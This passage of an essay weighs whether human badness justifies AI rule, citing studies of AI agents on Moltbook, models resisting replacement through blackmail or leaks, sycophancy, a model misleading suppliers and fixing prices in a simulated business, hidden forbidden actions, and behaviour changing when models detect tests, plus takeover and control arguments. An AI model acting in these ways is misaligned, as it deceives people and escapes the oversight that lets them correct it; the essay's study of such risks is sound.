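| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

For products, the models and the humans disagreed sharply, which Laurito and colleagues call implicit discrimination against humans. They consider the result for papers inconclusive because the human assistants also tended to prefer GPT-4's summaries, which may have been better written. The human comparison was small, and some models strongly tended to choose whichever option came first.

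The models don't seem to favour their own writing. Mixtral favoured GPT-4's advertisements even more strongly than GPT-4 did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A shared preference for a certain style is enough to explain the pattern. That preference could still hurt people whose job applications an AI sorts, but it isn't misanthropy, and it would probably help a person who wrote like a chatbot. The models tested are old, so the figures may not hold for the ones companies use now.

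### The manifestos on Moltbook

For a few days in early 2026, AI agents appeared to be condemning humanity on their own. Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit, opened on 28 January. Only agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Each agent was a language model connected to software that let it read and post. According to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*, an agent called "Evil" posted a manifesto titled "TOTAL PURGE" that called for human extinction. "Humans are a failure," it wrote. "Humans are made of rot and greed". Another agent mocked the manifesto as edgy. Its argument is much worse than Dietrich's because it moves from human badness to extinction without giving a reason to expect machines to do better.

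Such posts were rare. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts for keywords and classed 646 (0.47 percent) as anti-human and 13,644 (9.92 percent) as pro-human. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise describes a mostly agreeable or neutral tone. The friendliness is also doubtful evidence, because the site gave agents a file of instructions that suggested topics, including something they had helped "your human" with that day.

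Upvote counts on the site were unreliable. A post called "NUCLEAR WAR" had more than 730,000 upvotes, although Zhang's archive contained only 27,269 agents. One agent had published working code for cheating the voting system. Three of the four highest-scoring posts, which urged AIs to seek autonomy, came from members of a group of four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that somebody was running the accounts with a script.

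Li (2026) traced those four accounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* and also tried to measure how much people influenced the rest. The software normally woke an agent every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each agent's posts by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3, although both average four hours. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent fell in the first group, 55 percent in the second, and the rest in between.

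Li concludes that people were behind the viral posts, including the anti-human ones, but the evidence for the anti-human posts is weaker than for some others. The first agent to post anti-human material scored 0.88, which is in the unclear middle range. Li relies more on the fall in anti-human posts, from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of the total, after a security failure closed the site for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. The posts supposedly fell because the people prompting them had gone, but Li is inconsistent about which agents returned first, reporting in one place that it was the human-run ones and in another that it was the autonomous ones. The posts may also have declined because the joke had got old.

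Some human involvement is certain. Owners chose their agents' personalities, which probably influenced the posts of agents such as one named "Evil". The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that outsiders could post as any agent. A Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

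Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests asking what caused the agents' posts and what effects they had, rather than whether the agents meant them. The manifesto had little effect outside the site, and a bored owner may have caused it. It shows that a language model can state, or at least repeat, a misanthropic case for extinction, but people who had asked models to play villains already knew this.

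### When a virtuous AI resists control

An AI might also resist human control because it thinks well of itself, without thinking badly of people. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested something close to this by training models on three constitutions. The "virtuous" one drew on Aristotle's account of how a rational being flourishes, and encouraged honesty, justice, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence. The "subordinate" one drew on his notorious account of the natural slave, and encouraged obedience and acceptance of an assigned role. The third was a generic constitution for a helpful and harmless assistant.

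The team trained a model on corrected versions of its own answers. The model first answered a request badly, for instance by explaining how to steal a grandfather's wallet, and the answer was then criticised and rewritten according to one of the constitutions. The team began with the small model Mistral 7B and repeated the main tests with two larger ones, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

To measure existential risk, the team asked whether models agreed with 779 statements about things like gaining power or escaping monitoring. Then they gave models jobs at fictional organisations. In 50 scenarios another AI, playing someone with apparent authority, pressed the model to give up some control or resources. In 240 others, the model read in staff emails that the organisation planned to replace it, restrict its tools or require approval for its actions.

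The virtuous models scored riskiest on all these tests, and the subordinate ones safest. The order reversed on ordinary misuse, such as requests for help with weapons, harassment or misinformation. The virtuous models reliably refused these requests, while the subordinate ones were easier to talk into helping. Further training on the virtuous constitution made an already safe generic model riskier, but no easier to misuse.

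This is a problem for Dietrich, who expects morally superior machines to be safe for us. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that such machines might let us flourish, but that our flourishing "would not be entirely up to us". It's also a problem for anyone who hopes obedient AI would be safe, since an obedient AI behaves no better than the people giving it orders.

However, the title claims more than the experiments can support. A constitution that encourages autonomy and self-worth will produce models that value autonomy, so part of the result follows from how the team defined virtue. In the email scenarios, the team counted asking managers to reconsider as acting against the decision, along with blackmail and leaking secrets, though a good employee would only ever do the first. The study also had no constitution for an agent that has firm values, objects openly and still accepts correction,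 which is roughly what Anthropic says it wants for now.

### Are today's models nicer than people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, shares Adelstein's impression that today's models are nicer than people. This is easy to believe in ordinary conversation, where models are patient at any hour and rarely insult anyone. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play the dictator game and other economic games, and it was more generous and cooperative than the average human player. But GPT-4 gave up nothing by being generous, whereas people in these experiments usually give up money they could have spent.

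Some of the niceness is flattery, and a model that flatters people is a poor judge of them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with people who answered similar requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who received flattering answers became less willing to make up after a quarrel, but trusted the model more. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so flattering it broke the company's rules, which OpenAI blamed on how it had weighted user feedback.

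A model that seems kind may also just be obedient. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) used a die-rolling test of honesty, but let players delegate the reporting to a person or an AI model. People did better than the models by this measure. When told to cheat outright, human agents often refused, while models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly complied.

Models can also behave badly when a task rewards it. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, misled suppliers and arranged to fix prices with competitors. It did well financially. The money wasn't real and the instructions encouraged ruthlessness, but many politicians also feel pressure to win.

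Newer models do better on many safety tests, but a better-aligned model can still be more dangerous to put in charge. In its April 2026 system card, which describes its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by nearly every measure. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest misalignment risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. Early versions of the model had sometimes taken forbidden actions and tried to hide them.

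Good test results are hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer 55 percent of the time when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, but only 6.5 percent of the time when it treated the situation as a test. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions such as withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the model also mentioned being tested more often, which probably explains part of the improvement.

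Even accurate test results can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 realistic tests, its true rate of serious misconduct could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If a government run by that model made a million important decisions, that rate would mean 3,000 cases of serious misconduct. Ruling would also put the model in a different situation from the one tested. Companies can retrain chatbots or switch them off, and developers adjust them towards answers that people like. An AI ruler might face neither pressure, and could face temptations that no user has offered it.

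The same doubt applies to people, since a kind neighbour may make a terrible president. But human candidates often have a record in lower offices, and rivals eager to publicise the worst of it. Under Adelstein's own conditions for a handoff, AIs would need a comparable record, which they can't build through polite conversation.

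## If people are badly flawed, does it follow that AI should decide for them?

Even if Dietrich is right about human conduct and an AI would make important decisions better than any human government, the case for AI rule has two gaps. Being good at making decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for others, and the AI that people build and install may not be as good as the argument assumes. Philosophers debated similar gaps long before computers, because people have often cited human badness as a reason to give somebody great power.

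### Hobbes, Kant and Locke on the need for a master

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Two people who want the same thing therefore both hope to get it, and become enemies. Some people also enjoy conquest, so those who would be content with little have to gather power, or strike first, to be safe. Without a common power to frighten them all, people live in a state of war. Hobbes compares this to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, not just a shower or two. His remedy is for people to agree with one another to give their right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so it can't break the agreement, and its subjects may not punish it.

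Hobbes's argument is less misanthropic than its reputation. He reminds his readers that they lock their chests even against their own children and servants, and says that neither he nor they "accuse man's nature in it". In his account, a few conquerors and a lot of uncertainty are enough to produce a war of all against all. He never claims that the sovereign is wiser or kinder than anyone else. He argues for a single power, whatever its character, which gives no special reason to choose an AI.

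An AI might also remove the one real limit Hobbes leaves on a sovereign's power. Subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and a human sovereign depends on other people for the strength to do so. A king whose soldiers go home has very little power. An AI with machines to police the streets and run the power stations might not need anyone's cooperation.

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), agrees that people need a master, because each of them wants laws for everyone and exceptions for himself. But the master must also be human, so he too is an animal who needs a master. Electing a group of rulers doesn't help, since each of them will abuse his freedom if nobody has authority over him. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, because from wood as crooked as humanity "nothing perfectly straight can be built".

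John Locke had attacked absolute monarchy a century earlier, in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who accept an absolute ruler for safety are like people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Subjects of such a ruler can take one another to court, but they cannot appeal to anyone against the ruler. Locke also thought that power does not improve anyone's character, and that a man who would be violent in the woods would be no better on a throne.

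Locke relies on a low view of people as much as Hobbes does, but he uses it to oppose absolute power. He argues that an absolute ruler has the same faults as everyone else, and that his subjects have no one to appeal to if he wrongs them. The first objection wouldn't apply to an AI with none of our faults, but the lack of appeal would still be a problem. Locke also describes how early peoples trusted a good ruler and so set no limits on the office, then suffered under worse successors who had the same unlimited power. AI companies release new models every few months, so a country that trusted one model with such power would face the same risk when another replaced it.

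### Does AI escape Kant's problem?

Kant thought people could not find a master outside the human race. An AI looks like one, because it has no children to favour and no evolved fear of death. But people have to build and train it, and they have the same flaws as everyone else.

Huw Price and Karina Vold, philosophers at Cambridge, largely agree that people behave badly. They say that "we ourselves do rather poorly" by the standards we would want machines to meet, and that a superintelligence that behaved as we do would make our worst habits far more dangerous. They therefore want machines that are ethically better than people. But people have to specify what the machines should aim for while they are confused about their own ideals and disagree with one another, which Price and Vold call the "getting started" problem. People also ignore the suffering of strangers very easily. Price and Vold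 argue that we couldn't trust even our own side's AI if we had taught it that some suffering doesn't matter.

Still, people often make things more exact than anything they started with. Engineers can make three nearly perfect flat plates out of three rough ones by pressing them together in different pairs and scraping away the high spots until every pair fits. They don't need a flat surface to start with, because mismatches between the plates reveal the bumps. Moral training can work a little like this. People who tell lies can still recognise a lie and give it a low score, so an AI could learn to be more honest than its trainers. The method fails when all the trainers have the same blind spot, because none of them notices the error. Eighteenth-century slave traders, for example, might have trained an AI to be scrupulous about contracts but indifferent to the enslaved people on their ships.

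### Would a human usurper be worse?

If flawed people control powerful AI, one of them may use it to take over the world. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson compares that danger with a takeover by the AI itself. He expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than people do. Evolution and ordinary life often reward people for being selfish when they can get away with it, whereas developers can watch a model far more closely than any society watches its members, and can mostly reward it for behaving well.

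But those who seize power aren't average. A person willing to take over the world is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and if an AI takes over, some of its training has failed badly. We also know roughly how much people's values vary, while an AI's values could be very strange. Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves of values and a cutoff, where only minds below the cutoff seize power.

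He gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate the comparison. In it, higher scores mean better values, and only those scoring below −1 seize power. The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average.

| | Average of all | Spread | Share below −1 | Average of those below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.53 |
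| AI with widely varying values | 0.5 | 2 | 23% | −2.16 |
| AI that varies as much as humans | 0.5 | 1 | 7% | −1.44 |

Even if AIs are better than people on average, an AI usurper can be worse than a human one, because a wide spread in how good AIs are puts more of them at the terrible end. If AIs vary only as much as humans do, the AI usurper is slightly better. But if only people who scored below −2 were ruthless enough to seize the world, human usurpers would average −2.37, worse than AI usurpers with either spread.

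Davidson thinks the cutoff is "not quite the right way to think about it". Whether a person seizes power depends mostly on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they ultimately want. For an AI, it depends largely on corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. Developers might give an AI good aims but fail to make it corrigible, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence of bad values. Suppose half of AI takeovers happened for this reason and involved AIs with average values. In the wide-spread case, the AI usurpers' average would rise from −2.16 to −0.83, well above the human usurpers' −1.53. But if half of human usurpers also had ordinary values and merely lacked scruples, their average would rise to −0.76, almost level with the AIs'. The reply therefore helps the AI only if seizing power is weaker evidence about an AI's values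 than about a person's. Davidson gives some reason to think it is, since callous and self-obsessed people seem especially likely to want to rule.

He adds that people are more capable of sadism and revenge than AIs, and that a superintelligence would make fewer disastrous blunders, though a human dictator who took AI advice might avoid them too. But he also expects future AIs to spend much of their training on automatically scored tasks. Such training rewards productivity more than kindness, and might produce AIs that fill the future with things people wouldn't value. He ends up "leaning towards" the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

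One reader commenting on the original LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls earlier discussions concluding that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that about half of all living people would die if misaligned AIs took over, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. A human dictator would usually want to keep some people alive to rule over. All these estimates are guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet.

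Even if Davidson is right, his argument gives little support for a handoff. He ranks two catastrophes, and being the less terrible usurper doesn't give anyone a claim to govern. In a handoff, people would also choose AIs that had passed their tests instead of getting whichever one broke free.

### The pets of kind owners

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", as Tony Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

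Adelstein's main answer to this charge is that democratic participation may matter only for its results. In his Bentham's Bulldog essay on handoffs, he also argues that if it is wrong to take people's decisions away from them, AIs that reason about morality better than we do will probably notice this and leave people to run most things for themselves.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, would not be reassured by that. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He makes the same objection to the God Machine, and in this paper he takes his account of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On that account, laws need not dominate people as a master does, because citizens can challenge them and, as a last resort, overthrow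 the government. As a test of this freedom, Pettit suggests checking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners.

Adelstein's second answer misses the objection. An AI that left people alone because it judged this to be best would be behaving as a kind master does. Sparrow would require the AI to be unable to act against us, even if it were guaranteed never to want to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. This is a very demanding standard. He admits that his ideas are hard to apply to a ruler certain to stay friendly, and most of the world already depends on the restraint of a few nuclear-armed leaders whom it can't vote out. This dependence may show only that domination is common, but it makes AI harder to treat as a unique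 threat to freedom.

A reader commenting on Adelstein's essay at Forethought separates control over one's own life from control over the state. The reader points out that most people have hardly any political power now and might have more say in their own lives under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius". Someone in a police state might reasonably accept such a ruler. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, so his objection weighs heavily against a handoff but doesn't rule it out.

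Adelstein's best reply is that if digital minds turn out to be conscious and vastly outnumber us, permanent human rule would subject them to the domination that Sparrow doesn't want for people. Anyone who objects to domination should object to that as well. But the natural remedy is for humans and digital minds to share power, which is far from giving AIs all of it.

### Who could rewrite the ruler?

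Another reader in the same discussion worries most about capture, where someone takes control of an institution for their own ends. A company or state can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can do to a human official. Giving digital minds the vote could make this worse, because the powerful could create huge numbers of them to vote as instructed.

Adelstein's essay suggests that governments could forbid powerful AIs that serve a single company or state, and perhaps build the AIs that govern through an international project. Alternatively, governments could require AIs from rival developers to agree before a plan goes ahead. In the discussion, he also argues that AIs under the sway of huge corporations wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't be the AIs he has in mind. The reader answers that owners could make their AIs truly virtuous, wait for the handoff, and change them afterwards.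 That seems right, because Adelstein's conditions mostly describe the AIs at the moment they take over, and capture can happen at any time afterwards. If the chance of capture were 1 percent each year, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent.

Requiring rival AIs to agree does help. If three AIs each have a 10 percent chance of secretly serving somebody's interests, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that a single event, such as a government forcing every developer to comply, corrupts all three, the chance that all three are compromised is at least 5 percent.

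Ownership also affects who is really in charge. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the claim that AI wrongly coerces people when it imposes values they never accepted, and treats the AI as only the means of coercion. On that view, the people who chose the values do the coercing. The paper also explains how much a defender of democratic control has to prove:

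- AI can coerce people through the values built into it.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic choice of values would justify it.
- Leaving the choice to experts would not.

### Poor judges choosing a good ruler

People will also have to decide whether an AI is fit to govern before the first handoff, and the worse their judgement is, the less we can trust that decision. If one in five candidate AIs were secretly unfit and examiners judged 90 percent of candidates correctly, less than 3 percent of the AIs that passed would be unfit. If the examiners judged only 60 percent correctly, the share would be about 14 percent. A critic who calls people hopeless judges of character and morality therefore can't also rely on them to choose a good AI to govern them.

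This difficulty has two parts. People need to know whether an AI is hiding its aims, and whether its moral views are correct when they differ from ours. Adelstein is fairly optimistic about the first. He says that tools for understanding AI are improving, and that people can hand over more power as they gain assurance. He also remarks that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. But an AI could keep people alive and still govern them badly, so survival alone wouldn't show that we had solved it.

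For the second part, he suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical skill. An AI that one reader asked to criticise the essay called verification a fatal flaw, since philosophers who can't agree on population ethics can't write a test that shows an AI has solved it. "Fatal" is too strong, because people can check whether an AI notices contradictions, understands the opposing case and changes its mind for good reasons. These are signs of good thinking, but a brilliant lawyer can show many of them while arguing for the wrong side.

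Rost argues that the problem becomes worse as the gap in ability grows. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can change its mandate or replace its head. These checks work separately, so if one is weak the others may hold. But they all require someone outside the bank who can tell whether it is doing well. With a superintelligence, there may be no such person, and then every check fails. Judging the AI by results doesn't fully solve this, because people also have to know whether they are measuring the right results, and the AI might be the only one able to tell. Rost's standards come from democratic theory, so a defender of AI rule could say they assume the answer, but even someone who cares only about results needs a way to find out what they are.

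### Taking the power back

Critics say a handoff can't be undone. Adelstein replies that the same worry applies to leaving people in charge, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He says it isn't obviously safer for humans to hold power that might later pass to AI than for AI to hold power that might later pass back to humans. He also reports that today's models seem more cautious about locking in values than most people are, and he thinks developers should train them to be very cautious about it.

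People who keep power can still hand it to an AI later, but once they do, they can get it back only if the AI lets them. A legal right to take it back would work only if the AI chose to obey the law. Rost sees three ways to make a superintelligence accept correction. It could have the right values, have limits it can't get around, or be too weak to resist. The first requires alignment to have worked, nobody has demonstrated the second, and the third contradicts the idea that it is superintelligent. He also leaves open the possibility that a very capable AI might see its own good reasons to accept correction.

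The value of waiting is easy to underestimate. Suppose AI rule has an 80 percent chance of being better than human rule by 10 points a year and a 20 percent chance of being worse by 30. A permanent handoff today would gain an average of 2 points a year. If ten more years of testing would reveal which case is true, waiting would gain nothing for those ten years, but people would then hand over control only if the AI was good, for an average gain of 8 points a year. The total gain from waiting would be larger by the fourteenth year. A handoff that people really could reverse would be better still, since they would learn the truth while getting some of the benefit. The example assumes that the tests work and that people don't ruin the world in the meantime, and a pessimist about people will doubt the second.

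### Keeping people in the decision

People can divide authority in many ways, so human rule and AI rule aren't the only options. The AI looks better when Adelstein compares a wise superintelligence with a random president who merely consults one, but nobody has to choose a president at random.

The simplest arrangement is to let AI advise and people decide. Rost describes a 2016 case in which a Wisconsin court did roughly this. It let judges consider a program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, with warnings about the program's limits, but did not let the program determine the sentence. This works as long as judges can form their own opinions. If an AI is so much more capable than people that nobody can assess its advice, they may approve everything it suggests, and it would then be in control without any formal handoff. Adelstein has the opposite worry, that people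 would ignore the most important advice. Both could happen, with people approving advice they don't understand and rejecting advice they don't like.

Shared rule would require both people and an AI to approve important measures. The invented figures below assume that they make their mistakes independently.

| Who must approve | Good measures passed, out of 100 | Harmful measures passed, out of 100 |
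|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80 | 30 |
| AI alone | 95 | 5 |
| Both | 76 | 1.5 |

The AI alone does much better than people alone, as advocates of AI rule claim. But requiring both to approve a measure is better still if a harmful measure does more than about 5.4 times as much damage as a good one does good. People, though less competent, sometimes catch errors that the AI misses. Toru Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. He treats differences in how people understand the world as a way to distribute error detection, and would use AI to mediate between those views instead of putting it in charge. The benefit shrinks if the AI can talk people into anything, or if it learned its blind spots from them. Requiring both also blocks 19 good measures that the AI alone would have passed, which might include the reforms Adelstein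 cares about most.

Shared rule is too slow when a decision can't wait. For urgent threats, people could give an AI a narrow job, such as stopping cyberattacks, and require regular votes to renew it. The Romans gave dictators great power in emergencies for no more than six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Later dictators kept power longer, and Julius Caesar took the office for life. Rost expects a limited AI mandate to grow because legislatures may add new tasks if the AI did the old ones well, a crisis may push it past its limits, and the boundaries between tasks may be unclear from the start. He thinks fixed limits and independent courts could deal with much of this.

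People can also improve their institutions without giving AI any authority. Kant calls humanity crooked wood, but he still has hope for politics. He compares citizens under good laws to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each competes with its neighbours for light, while a tree alone grows twisted. The fall in English homicide and the end of smallpox show that ordinary people with better institutions can do far better than their ancestors. AI could help by checking public accounts or predicting the effects of a law, and people could stop using it if it did the job badly. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the important decisions are only a few years away, because institutions usually take much longer to change.

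### What distrust of people supports

A low opinion of people applies to AI builders as well as to presidents. If power tempts nearly everyone, it will tempt the executives who own the models, the engineers who can alter them and the officials who can order those alterations. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. He argued for dividing power so that ambitious people would restrain one another. Sparrow suggests that thinkers funded by powerful technology firms have an interest in overlooking domination. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

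Pessimism about people therefore weakens both the case for human rule and the case for trusting those who would build an AI government. Suppose that human rulers have a 50 percent chance of badly abusing their power, and that AI alignment has a 10 percent chance of failing. An AI government goes wrong if its builders abuse their control over it or if alignment fails. If the builders are as bad as other powerful people, the chance of this is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55 percent. Under these assumptions, AI government is never safer than human rule, however pessimistic we are about people, because it carries the same risk of abuse plus the risk of alignment failure.

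The result changes if builders are only half as likely as human rulers to abuse their position. AI government then goes wrong 32.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for human rule. But if human rulers have only a 10 percent chance of abusing their power, and builders are still half as likely to do so, the figures are 14.5 and 10 percent, and human rule is safer. So a low view of people can favour AI government, but only if AI builders are also much easier to keep honest than governments. Outside inspectors, legal limits on companies and protection for staff who report wrongdoing would help make that true, so someone who wants AI to rule because people abuse power has a strong reason to want these safeguards in place first.
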